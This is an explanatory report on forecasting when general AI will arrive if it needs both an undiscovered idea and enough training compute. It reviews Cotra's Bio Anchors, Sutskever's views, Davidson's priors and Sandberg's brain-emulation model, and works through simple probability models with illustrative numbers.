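# Forecasting general AI when it needs both a missing idea and enough compute

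## Two accounts of what general AI is waiting for

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition. It reports that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, while the median in the latest large survey of AI researchers is 2047 for a slightly different milestone, machines that outperform people at every task.

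Part of the disagreement is about what is delaying general AI. On one account, researchers more or less have the methods but lack the computing power, so forecasting general AI means estimating how much it needs and when someone will be able to afford it. On the other, researchers lack an idea, and more computing power will not make up for that. General AI could easily need both an idea that nobody has had and more computing power than anyone can yet afford.

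### Compute and hazard

Compute is the amount of computation used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A system trained with 10^25 FLOP used two OOMs more compute than GPT-3.

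Training compute is the compute a developer uses to produce one AI system. Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas, mostly in smaller runs where they change something and see whether it helps. A developer may have to divide the same chips between the two, but only training compute directly affects how large a system anyone can build.

Researchers also learn to get more out of each operation. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of current algorithms, so a training method that reaches the same result with a third of the FLOP triples the effective compute of the same chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient.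 The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold increase in effective compute per year, with considerable uncertainty in every factor.

Discoveries do not follow a growth curve like that. Forecasters usually model them with a hazard, the chance per year that something happens given that it has not happened yet. As an illustration, if the hazard of finding some idea is a constant 7% a year, the chance that nobody has found it after ten years is 0.93^10, or about 48%. If nobody has found it by then, the chance of finding it in the eleventh year is still 7%.

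### Dating general AI by compute

The first forecasters to work this way used the human brain as their benchmark. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's operations per second and predicted in 1988 that general AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, each predicted the late 2020s.

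Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, produced the most influential version. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020) estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. The report became known as Bio Anchors, and a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains its method. Cotra first estimated how much training compute such a system would need, using several comparisons with biology. Some start from the computing capacity of a human brain and add more compute the further ahead the system must be able to plan, from seconds to weeks or years. The comparison with the highest estimate adds up all the computation in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. According to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, the weights Cotra gave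 these comparisons totalled 90%, and she kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

She then projected the supply of compute by estimating how fast chips would get cheaper, how much developers would be willing to spend, and how much more algorithmic progress would let them do with each operation. Combining the distribution of requirements with this rising supply gives a probability for each year, with a median of 2050.

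Algorithmic progress is the part that involves ideas. Cotra separated steady gains in efficiency from the chance of a "breakthrough", which would take the difficulty of training a transformative system from "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Her growth figures describe the steady gains. They rest mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers and found that the best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, the landmark classifier of 2012, to match its performance. The compute required had therefore halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because nobody can optimise directly for a system that does not exist yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on any other.

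Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the one that mattered. Astral Codex Ten, relying on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, reports that she came close on spending and chip prices but put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when later data show about 200%. Her figure was too low because AlexNet was an easy target by then, and efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more is left to gain. Together, her estimates implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but the measured factor was 10.7. If general AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, the gap that Astral Codex Ten mentions, closing it would take about 22 years at Cotra's rate and under 12 at the measured rate. This is only an illustration, since Cotra spread her requirement over a wide range.

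Cotra moved her date from 2050 to 2040 in 2022. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in 2026, she said that AI able to beat the best human experts at any task one can do remotely from a computer would come "probably in the early 2030s". In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 5% chance that AI surpassing the world's leading expert in every domain would arrive by the end of that year. By August she judged, in another post on the blog, that AI systems were reaching her milestone tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, though she did not think this meant she had to raise her odds on the extreme outcomes automatically. These milestones differ from the one in the 2020 report, so the dates do not form a single series, but her forecasts have clearly moved earlier.

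### Dating general AI by insight

Ilya Sutskever is the most prominent recent proponent of the other account. He was chief scientist of OpenAI and is now at Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he co-founded. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when every company put more compute and data into the same recipe because doing so reliably improved results. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he expects a return to research, "just with big computers".

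Sutskever thinks the missing piece is the ability to generalise. He compares current models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and goes on to the better career. Sutskever does not think inherited knowledge explains why people generalise better than models. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people learn those well too. So he infers that human brains use some better principle of learning, and that machines could use it as well, since people are proof that it exists.

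The argument is decent evidence that a gap exists and can be filled, but weaker evidence that ordinary improvement will fail to fill it. Sutskever declined to describe the principle he has in mind, so outsiders cannot test it, and SSI has raised $3 billion to pursue ideas of this sort. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) includes his clarification, made two days after the first reports of the interview, that scaling will keep bringing improvements and progress will not stall, but "something important" will still be missing. Asked for a date, he gave 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a person does. This target again differs from RAND's, since such a system might know very little when it is released and learn each job by doing it.

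Some forecasters on the compute side recognise the same gap. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose model extrapolates from effective compute and measured performance, generally doubts claims about what current methods cannot do, because so many supposed limits have been overcome in the past decade. He makes two exceptions, continual learning (going on learning after release) and data efficiency, which are very close to what Sutskever complains of. Kokotajlo already sees some progress on both. His median date for AI that can take over all of a company's coding has since moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He and Sutskever disagree about whether overcoming these limits takes a new principle or just more of the work already under way.

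Genewein and colleagues think the present pace of progress might continue to the end of the decade without major obstacles, but that the current paradigm might equally reach its limits by then.

### Three meanings of "an idea is needed"

People who say that general AI needs a new idea can mean quite different things, and the forecast depends on which they mean.

People who say general AI needs a missing idea may mean that no amount of compute would be enough without it. This is hard to defend, because evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and a large enough simulation of evolution could presumably do so again. Anyone who accepts that the simulation would work can't also hold that the idea is strictly necessary. Cotra's most extravagant comparison is in effect an estimate of the compute such a simulation would need, roughly twenty orders of magnitude more than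 GPT-3 needed.

A more reasonable claim is that nobody can build general AI without the idea at any level of compute they could afford. "Missing idea" here means a conceptual advance, not yet found, that is necessary in this sense. Cotra's "breakthrough" is the same notion seen from the other side. The claim depends on the budget, so it can stop being true. If compute became cheap enough, developers could build general AI by brute force, using far more compute instead of the idea.

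The missing idea may instead only speed up progress. Sutskever's example is the value function, a component that estimates partway through a task how well things are going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a system works through thousands of steps and learns nothing until the final answer is graded. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a value function would give the system a similar early signal. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, but he says that anything done with a value function can also be done without one, "just more slowly". Ideas like this count as part of effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an idea that cuts the requirement tenfold brings general AI forward by one year.

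Sutskever's main claim seems to be the middle one. He does not say that no amount of compute would be enough, and a hundredfold increase is fairly small by the standards of this debate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. Sutskever could be right about a hundredfold increase, and that would still leave open whether a millionfold increase would be enough.

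### What each date leaves out

A forecaster who uses compute to predict when general AI will arrive is estimating when developers will pass a compute threshold, the amount of training compute that would be enough for general AI once the missing idea is known. If developers pass the threshold without the idea, they get better versions of the systems they already had. Sutskever imagines something like this for the leading companies. He thinks they could earn enormous revenues while their approach stalls short of a humanlike learner.

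Leaving breakthroughs out of the model can therefore make the forecast too late or too early. If general AI needs no breakthrough, an unexpected one can only bring it sooner, so the forecast errs on the late side. If it does need one, the forecast may be far too early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, criticized Cotra's report for putting the date too late. As Astral Codex Ten retells it, he argued that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find a new paradigm well before the 2050s, so general AI would come early either way. His argument needs only one of these routes to work, whereas the missing-idea claim is that general AI requires both a new idea and enough compute.

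Simply raising the requirement in the compute model does not capture the wait for a missing idea well. A reviewer of Cotra's draft suggested a similar adjustment for data, in which a reader who thinks data is the real bottleneck shifts probability towards very large requirements and uses a different trend for how they fall. That works tolerably for a shortage that eases year by year, but an idea arrives on a particular day, and until then no trend in the requirement shows how close it is.

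The good record of compute trends does not settle the question either. Astral Codex Ten points out that progress since 2020 has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed, with nothing it would count as a paradigm shift. This is evidence against people who expected scaling to fail early. But progress could also stay smooth for a long time while an idea is still missing, as Sutskever predicts.

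Forecasters on the insight side, by contrast, overlook compute. A hazard rate describes the search for an idea, but not the machines needed to run it. Sutskever lists ideas and the means of carrying them out, including compute, as separate bottlenecks. He recalls that in the 1990s some researchers had good ideas, but their computers were so small that their demonstrations convinced nobody. He also allows that human neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case a machine that learns as people do could need much more compute than he expects. His forecast of 5 to 20 years has to cover both finding the idea and building the machine, and he doesn't say how he divides the time between them.

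## The basic model: arrival waits for the later of two dates

If general AI needs both the missing idea and enough compute, it arrives when the second of the two turns up. Let T_idea be the date on which someone finds the idea, and T_compute the date on which developers can first afford a training run above the compute threshold, both counted in years from now. The arrival date is then the larger of the two numbers:

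T = max(T_idea, T_compute)

Unless a source is named, the formulas and calculations below are this report's own, derived from standard probability, and their numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

Write F(t) for the probability that something has happened by year t. General AI can exist by year t only if both conditions hold by then. If the two dates are independent, meaning that knowing one would tell a forecaster nothing about the other, the two probabilities multiply:

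F(t) = F_idea(t) × F_compute(t)

So if there is a 60% chance that someone has found the idea by a given year, and a 50% chance that there is enough compute by then, the chance of general AI by that year is 30%.

Engineers use the same formula for backup equipment. A "parallel" system, such as a set of pumps any one of which can do the job, fails only when every component has failed, so the chance that it has failed by a given date is the product of the components' chances of having failed by then. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter on reliability, gives this rule. In the forecasting case, the components are the two obstacles, and general AI stays out of reach as long as either one remains.

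### The running example

Suppose that the largest training run today uses 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^30, and training compute grows by 0.6 OOMs (roughly fourfold) a year. The gap is three OOMs, so compute reaches the threshold in year 5. Suppose also that the discovery hazard is a constant 7% a year, and that researchers can look for the idea from the start, however much compute they have. If the hazard acts continuously, the chance that the idea is still missing after t years is e^(−0.07t).

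For the first five years, general AI is impossible because no machine is big enough. In year 5 its probability jumps from zero to 30%, the chance that someone has already found the idea. In the other 70% of cases the idea arrives last, and from year 5 on the chance of discovering it is 7% a year.

The median arrival time is 9.9 years, the same as it would be without the compute requirement. The mean is 15.1 years. (There is a 70% chance that the idea is still missing at year 5, and it then takes another 14.3 years on average, so the mean is 5 + 0.70 × 14.3, or about 15.1.) Without the compute requirement, the mean would be 14.3 years, so the requirement adds less than a year. It delays arrival only when the idea comes before year 5, and by five years at most.

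That effect is mild, and it depends on knowing the compute threshold, which nobody knows. Cotra's biological comparisons alone give estimates that span many orders of magnitude.

### When nobody knows the threshold

Suppose instead that the threshold could lie anywhere from 10^28 to 10^36 FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely (a log-uniform distribution). Training compute passes the bottom of this range after 1.7 years and the top in year 15. It has an even chance of being enough by year 8.3.

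| Year | Compute suffices | Idea found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 30% | 7% |
| 8.3 | 50% | 44% | 22% |
| 9.9 | 62% | 50% | 31% |
| 12.9 | 84% | 59% | 50% |
| 15 | 100% | 65% | 65% |

A forecaster who considers only compute gives a median of 8.3 years, and one who considers only the idea gives 9.9. The median for having both is 12.9 years. Using the later of the two separate medians would give too early a date, since the probability of having both by year 9.9 is only 31%. The joint median can never be earlier than either separate median, because the probability of having both by a given year can't exceed the probability of having the idea or the probability of having enough compute. How much later it falls depends on how much the two distributions overlap. When compute was certain to suffice from year 5, the joint median stayed at 9.9, because after year 5 only the idea could still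 be missing.

The two conditions also change the shape of the forecast. General AI can arrive in a given short interval in two ways. Researchers may find the idea when compute already suffices, or compute may pass the threshold when someone already has the idea. If f stands for the rate at which probability accumulates, then

f(t) = f_idea(t) × F_compute(t) + f_compute(t) × F_idea(t)

At the start, neither condition is likely to hold, so both terms are close to zero and so is the hazard of general AI. In the example, the hazard is zero until year 1.7, when it jumps to about 0.8% a year. It rises to 3.7% in year 5 and 8.7% in year 10.

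By then it is higher than the discovery hazard, because the idea may already exist, in which case only compute is missing, and compute is growing fast. The hazard climbs to about 21% just before year 15 and then drops to 7%. The spike comes from the assumption that 10^36 FLOP is certain to be enough, and a distribution with a more gradual upper end would give a less sharp peak. The slow start does not depend on such details. If general AI instead required two discoveries, each with a constant hazard of 7% a year, the hazard of completing both would be under 1% a year at the end of the first year and 4.7% at the end of the tenth.

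If general AI as a whole has a single constant hazard, each year of effort has the same chance of success, provided none has come before, so a decade without success counts as ten full failures. Under the joint model, the chance starts lower, so we should expect some early years without success.

### When the search can't start without compute

The maximum formula lets two things happen at once: chips get cheaper while researchers think. Perhaps they can't overlap in this way. If the idea only shows its worth in a very large training run, the useful part of the search begins when compute suffices, and the two waits add up:

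T = T_compute + search time

In the running example, with the threshold back at 10^30, the mean is now 5 + 14.3 = 19.3 years instead of 15.1, and the median is 14.9 instead of 9.9. The means differ by 4.2 years, the average time the two waits would have overlapped. Reliability engineers make the same distinction. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards agency NIST, lists a "standby" model separately from the parallel one. A standby unit sits idle until the first unit fails, so their lifetimes add.

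Sutskever recalls that in the 1990s some researchers had good ideas, but their computers were too small to convince anyone. They came up with the ideas early, which fits the maximum formula, but the field could not tell which ideas were good until it had larger computers, which fits the sum. If recognising the missing idea counts as part of finding it, the right formula probably lies somewhere between the two, depending on how much of the search researchers can do on small machines.

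With a fixed threshold, using the sum instead of the maximum delays the median by five years, as much as raising the threshold by three orders of magnitude would delay the compute date.

### When the two dates are linked

The product formula also requires the two dates to be independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. A surge of investment pays for both chips and researchers, so it brings both dates forward. The dates could also move in opposite directions, because a company that only scales up its existing recipe passes the compute threshold sooner but spends less effort looking for new ideas.

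Probability theory limits how much such links can matter. In year 8.3 of the example with the uncertain threshold, the probability that compute suffices is 50%, and the probability that someone has found the idea is 44%. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 22%. It rises to its maximum of 44% if compute suffices in every scenario in which someone has found the idea. It can also be zero, because the two probabilities add up to 94%, which is less than 100%. A forecaster who knows both probabilities exactly, but nothing about how they are linked, can only say that the answer lies between 0 and 44%.

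The median moves less. It is 12.9 years if the two dates are independent, 9.9 years (the later of the separate medians) with the strongest possible positive link, and 13.5 years with the strongest negative link. The independent estimate is therefore near the late end of the range. If the main link between compute and ideas is the money that pays for both, the product formula, which assumes independence, puts general AI somewhat too late.

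A forecaster can avoid assuming independence by using a conditional probability. The chance that both conditions are met by year t is the chance that someone has found the idea by then, times the chance that compute suffices by then given that someone has found the idea. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) built a whole forecast this way in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, their entry in a contest held by Open Philanthropy. They set a demanding target of AI that does nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

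Two of the conditions are close to what a missing idea means here. Researchers must invent the necessary algorithms (an estimated 60% chance) and then find a way for such systems to learn faster than people do (40%). Two more concern hardware. The cost of running the system must fall far enough (16%), and industry must build enough chips and power plants (46%). These four probabilities multiply to just under 2%. The remaining six conditions, which include cheap robots and the absence of a derailing war, pandemic or depression, bring the product down to 0.4%.

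Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. They say such a calculation can go wrong if the forecaster overlooks alternative routes to the goal or uses a condition's ordinary probability where the conditional one belongs, and they believe they have avoided both mistakes. Some of their conditional probabilities differ a good deal from the unconditional ones they would have given. They expect industry to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today once the algorithms exist, which links the idea and the compute positively. They also expect regulation and war to become more likely then, which would make arrival less likely.

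The weakest of the ten figures is probably the 16%. It depends on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, and on the 80% chance they give that general AI needs an amount within four orders of magnitude of that. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report also from Open Philanthropy, uses 10^15, the median from a separate study by his colleague Joseph Carlsmith. That is at least a hundred thousand times lower, and outside their 80% range. A reader who trusts Carlsmith's figure would raise the 16% a great deal without changing the other probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's care over conditional probabilities is worth copying, but their 0.4% depends heavily on that one estimate, and on a target much harder than the one most forecasters have in mind.

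### What failure so far teaches

So far we have assumed that the discovery hazard is exactly 7%. Nobody knows the true value, and a long search without success is a reason to lower one's estimate.

A convenient way to describe the uncertainty is a gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that can't be negative. It has a mean m, which is the forecaster's first estimate of the hazard, and a shape k, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds it. After n years of search without success, the expected hazard is

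1 / (1/m + n/k)

With a mean of 7% and a shape of 1, which stands for a great deal of uncertainty, ten years of failure give 1 / (14.3 + 10), or 4.1%. The median time still to wait rises from 14.3 years to 24.3. (It starts at 14.3 and not at 9.9 because a forecaster who is unsure of the hazard has to allow for the possibility that it is tiny.)

But the ten years count as evidence only if researchers could have succeeded in them. If no machine was large enough to try the idea out, researchers would have failed whether the idea was easy or hard to find, so n is zero and the estimate stays at 7%. Two forecasters can start from the same opinion, look at the same ten years, and end up with hazards of 4.1% and 7% because they disagree about whether too little compute made success impossible.

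While compute is below the threshold, we can't learn anything about the discovery hazard from the absence of general AI. We can still learn something from the absence of the idea if researchers would have recognised it on the machines they had. If they wouldn't have, the idea might already be in an old paper, and general AI would need only enough compute and someone to try the idea again.

The same goes for the threshold, since a very large training run that does not produce general AI may have fallen short of the threshold or lacked the idea. In the example with the uncertain threshold, someone who knows only that general AI has not arrived by year 5 should lower the chance that compute already suffices from 25% to 19%, and the chance that somebody has the idea from 30% to 24%. Both changes are small because a lack of either compute or the idea would explain why general AI has not arrived.

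### Davidson's late start-time

The published version of this argument is in Davidson's report. He imagines someone who has been cut off from the world since 1956, the year the Dartmouth workshop founded the field, and has heard only how much effort has gone into general AI and that it has not succeeded. He asks what this person should believe about general AI. He treats the research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. A trial can be a calendar year, or a percentage increase in either the total researcher-years worked so far or the compute of the largest training run.

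The most important input is the first-trial probability, the initial estimate of the chance that the first trial succeeds. Davidson chose it by looking at comparable projects, including eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had pursued and reached, with a median time of 75 years. When each trial is a calendar year, he uses about 1 in 300, which gives a 25% chance of success within a century. A second input, the number of "virtual successes", determines how quickly failed trials lower the estimate, and Davidson mostly sets it to one. His updating rule is the gamma formula with trials in place of continuous time, the first-trial probability in place of the mean, and the number of virtual successes in place of the shape. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, a hundred failed trials lower an initial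 estimate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

The start-time is the input that concerns compute. Epoch AI describes it as the time before which failures provide no useful evidence about later trials. The obvious choice is 1956. Davidson's alternative is 2000, roughly the first year in which a billion dollars would buy machines that perform 10^15 FLOP per second, his figure for the brain. Choosing 2000 assumes that the first 44 years of AI research could not have succeeded because nobody could have afforded the hardware.

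When each trial is a calendar year, the effect of starting the count later depends on the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1 in 100, the 64 failures from 1956 to 2020 lower the yearly chance to 1 in 164, while counting only the 20 failures from 2000 lowers it to 1 in 120. The later start therefore raises the probability of general AI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, it raises it only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Someone who expected the project to take centuries would have expected the early failures, so leaving them out changes the forecast little.

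The difference is larger when the trials are increases in training compute, because compute has grown so fast that many trials have taken place since 1956. In one version of this model, Davidson counts trials only from 10^21 FLOP, the compute needed to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while its developers debug it. GPT-3, the largest system when he was writing, had used only about 300 times that much, so few trials had failed. The late start raises the probability of general AI by 2036 from about 12% to about 17%. When trials are increases in researcher-years, a start in 2000 raises his central estimate from 8% to 10% and his high estimate from 15% to 25%.

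These figures are all from 2021 and take account of failures only up to 2020. Davidson also calculated that his overall estimate for 2036, a weighted average over the different kinds of trial, would drop from 8.0% to 4.6% if general AI had not arrived by 2025. It drops partly because five more years of failure are evidence that general AI is hard to build, and partly because fewer years remain before 2036.

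Davidson gave the late start only 15% of the weight in his central estimate, though he gave it half when he considered compute-based trials alone. The late start is also crude, because it treats general AI as impossible before a single date and possible after it. The joint model can make this change gradual. A past year counts as evidence about the discovery hazard to the extent that compute might already have been sufficient, so a failure in 2020 weighs more than one in 1970, and neither weighs as much as a full trial.

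### Davidson's conjunctive model

Davidson also considered the possibility that general AI consists of several achievements, which might be separate abilities, such as planning and language, or separate breakthroughs. In his conjunctive model, each achievement has its own first-trial probability and its own history of failure, and the chance of having them all by some date is the product of their separate chances. This is the product formula from the start of the section, except that every condition is something researchers have to achieve, rather than a compute threshold that rising budgets will pass on a more or less predictable date.

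He then asked how the probability of general AI by 2036 changes as the number of conditions grows. Each column below starts from a different first-trial probability for the model with one condition.

| Number of conditions | Starting from 1/50 | Starting from 1/300 | Starting from 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

The figures, again from 2021, go up, although one would expect more conditions to make success harder. They go up because Davidson made each half of the project easier when he split it in two, to keep the chance of completing both within 100 years of 1956 at 25%. He had chosen his original first-trial probability to give general AI that same chance, and he thought the 25% figure already allowed for how much the project involves.

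The 5.4% in the middle of the table can be reproduced as follows. For two conditions to have a 25% chance of both being met over the century, each needs a 50% chance, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1 in 100. Each condition then has a 39% chance of being met by 2020, and there is a 15.4% chance that both are. By 2036, these chances rise to 45% and 20.0%. If both were not met by 2020, the chance that both will be by 2036 is (20.0 − 15.4) / (100 − 15.4), or 5.4%.

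The slow start explains this result. When several things all have to be in place, success in the first years is very unlikely, and since the total probability over the century stays the same, more of it falls in later years. In Davidson's calculations, the yearly chance of success in the conjunctive models overtakes that in the simple model after 25 to 50 years of effort. By 2020 the field was 64 years old, well past that point. He finds this pattern more realistic than the simple model's, in which general AI was more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later one.

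He also tried a sequential version, in which researchers have to complete the steps one after another, so the total time is the sum of the times for each step instead of the longest of them. This exaggerates the conjunctive model's pattern. The yearly chance of arrival stays low for longer, then is higher in later years to make up for it. With ten steps, it overtakes the simple model's yearly chance after about 50 years.

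The increase in the table depends on two assumptions, so it does not show that discovering an extra condition should make a forecaster expect general AI sooner. One is that the 100-year probability stays fixed, but a forecaster who had not thought of the second condition before should lower that probability first. The other is that the number of conditions already met is unknown. Davidson's model assumes only that at least one is still unmet, so in many of the scenarios it covers, a single step remains.

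The forecast changes a lot if several conditions are known to be unmet. Davidson calculates this in an appendix, using a deliberately generous first-trial probability of one half for each condition. After 64 years of failure, a single remaining condition has a 20% chance of being met by 2036. The chance that all remaining conditions are met by then is 4% if there are two and 0.8% if there are three. By 2120, the chances for one, two and three conditions rise to 61%, 37% and 22%. The claim that general AI lacks both an idea and the compute belongs with these cases rather than with the table, because it assumes two conditions are unmet now. But the multiplication can't simply carry over, because the compute condition has a growth rate rather than a history of unexplained failure.

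All these figures depend heavily on the assumption that the conditions are independent, which Davidson calls fairly unrealistic. In his extreme example, general AI requires 1,000 conditions and researchers have already met 997. A sensible observer would conclude that problems of this kind tend to get solved, but his model ignores that evidence. It treats each of the last three conditions as a hard problem that has gone unsolved through 64 years of effort, and puts the chance of meeting all three by 2036 below 1%.

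That objection is weaker when the two conditions are an idea and an amount of compute. These are such different things that the ease of building chips is little evidence of how hard the idea is to find. The threat to independence in this case is a causal link. Researchers use compute to look for ideas, so the growth in compute that brings the threshold closer may also raise the discovery hazard.

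## Which condition arrives last, and what follows from it

Two forecasters can agree on the date of general AI and still expect very different events. One may expect researchers to know what to build but have to wait for a large enough machine, while the other may expect large enough machines to exist for years before anyone has the idea. The condition met last is the binding one, because it sets the arrival date.

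### The chance that the idea comes last

If compute reaches the threshold in year τ, the idea binds whenever nobody has found it by then. For a constant discovery hazard λ, standard probability gives

P(idea binds) = e^(−λτ)

With the 7% hazard and five-year compute date of the running example, the result is e^(−0.35), or 70%. Other illustrative numbers give very different answers:

| Discovery hazard | Compute suffices in year 5 | In year 10 | In year 20 |
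|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 7% a year | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% a year | 37% | 14% | 2% |

If enough compute is 20 years away, even a forecaster who thinks the idea is very hard to find, with a hazard of 2% a year, should allow a one-in-three chance that compute arrives last. At a hazard of 7% a year, the idea and compute are equally likely to arrive last if compute is 9.9 years away, which is the median time to find the idea.

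In the version with an uncertain threshold, the idea arrives last with probability 58%, which is the average of e^(−λτ) over the possible compute dates. The date when general AI arrives is evidence of which condition delayed it. Compute is the last condition met in about 65% of the cases where general AI arrives before year 15. After year 15 the idea is always last, because training compute has already passed the highest threshold in the range. A very late arrival generally suggests that the delay came from the condition more likely to take extremely long. Here that is the idea, but only because the example puts a ceiling on the threshold.

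### What is missing if general AI has not arrived

Suppose a forecaster in year 8.3 of the uncertain version sees no general AI. Without that observation, the chance that the idea is missing would be 56%, and the chance that compute falls short would be 50%. The observation rules out the 22% of cases in which the idea has been found and there is enough compute. Rescaling the remaining 78% to 100% gives a 36% chance that both are missing, a 36% chance that only the idea is missing, and a 28% chance that only the compute is missing.

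So the idea is missing with probability 72% and the compute with probability 64%. These add up to more than 100% because both can be missing at once, so showing that one is missing doesn't show that the other is in place. But either shortage would explain why general AI has not arrived, so learning about one changes the probability of the other. The probability that the idea is missing would rise from 72% to 100% if the forecaster learned that compute suffices, and fall to 56% if she learned that it doesn't.

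| Year without general AI | Idea missing | Compute missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 81% | 57% |
| 8.3 | 72% | 64% | 36% |
| 12 | 77% | 40% | 17% |
| 15 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The chance that the idea is still missing falls at first, because researchers have had more time to find it. If general AI still hasn't arrived, the chance later rises again, because a shortage of compute becomes a less plausible explanation for the delay.

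The chance that the idea will come last, which is not among these figures, is about 64%. This includes the cases where only the idea is missing in year 8.3, and the cases where both are missing then but compute reaches the threshold first. When both are missing, compute reaches the threshold within 6.7 years, and the idea is still missing at that point about 80% of the time.

### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

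The most detailed model of this kind concerns a different technology, whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a one-to-one model of it on a computer. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated when it might arrive. He named four conditions: computers must be powerful enough, some project must be able to pay for them, scanners must reach the necessary resolution, and neuroscientists must know how to turn a scan into a working model.

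Nobody knows how finely a computer would have to simulate the brain, so Sandberg draws the level of detail at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology (the electrical behaviour of neurons). The level determines the computing power required, because a finer simulation has more parts. He then draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every order of magnitude equally likely.

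To project how much computing power a dollar will buy, he repeatedly resamples historical data from Koh and Magee and fits each sample with a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. By 2100, the 90% range across these curves runs from about 10^9 to 10^46 million instructions per second per dollar. The hardware date is the first year in which the project can afford enough computing power, so the first two conditions share one date.

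For scanning, Sandberg assumes that serious work starts within the next 30 years and then takes about ten years, give or take ten. He compares it to the Human Genome Project, an engineering effort whose length people can roughly judge. He assumes the neuroscience starts on the same date, but the time it takes is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg doubts that anyone can estimate that time well, because researchers won't know which past projects the work resembles until they are far into it. The time needed to find the missing idea is hard to estimate for the same reason.

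In each scenario, emulation arrives on the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates, which is the maximum formula with a third date added. The shared start links the scanning and neuroscience dates, so the model does not treat all three as independent. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Among those in which emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, and half fall between 2053 and 2080. Hardware comes last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

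He then repeated the exercise with an older dataset from the economist William Nordhaus, and again with an exponential curve that never levels off.

| | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | usually |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | |
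| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | |
| Hardware never suffices | 20% | 51% | none |

The Nordhaus data seem to make neuroscience the main obstacle instead of hardware, but much of this change comes from leaving out scenarios in which hardware fails. With those data, hardware never becomes good enough in 51% of scenarios, and the shares for the last condition appear to cover only the rest. If every failed scenario is counted as hardware-limited, hardware's share is about 65% with the first dataset and 67% with the second, so the two hardly differ on how often hardware is the obstacle.

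### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected that in the version he read, the price of computing approached a permanent minimum by about 2040. Hanson could accept that prices might fall more slowly, but he found it very hard to believe that they would soon stop falling for good while artificial computing still cost far more than the brain's. He also complained that the money available to a project never grows in the model, which would suggest that economic growth had stopped.

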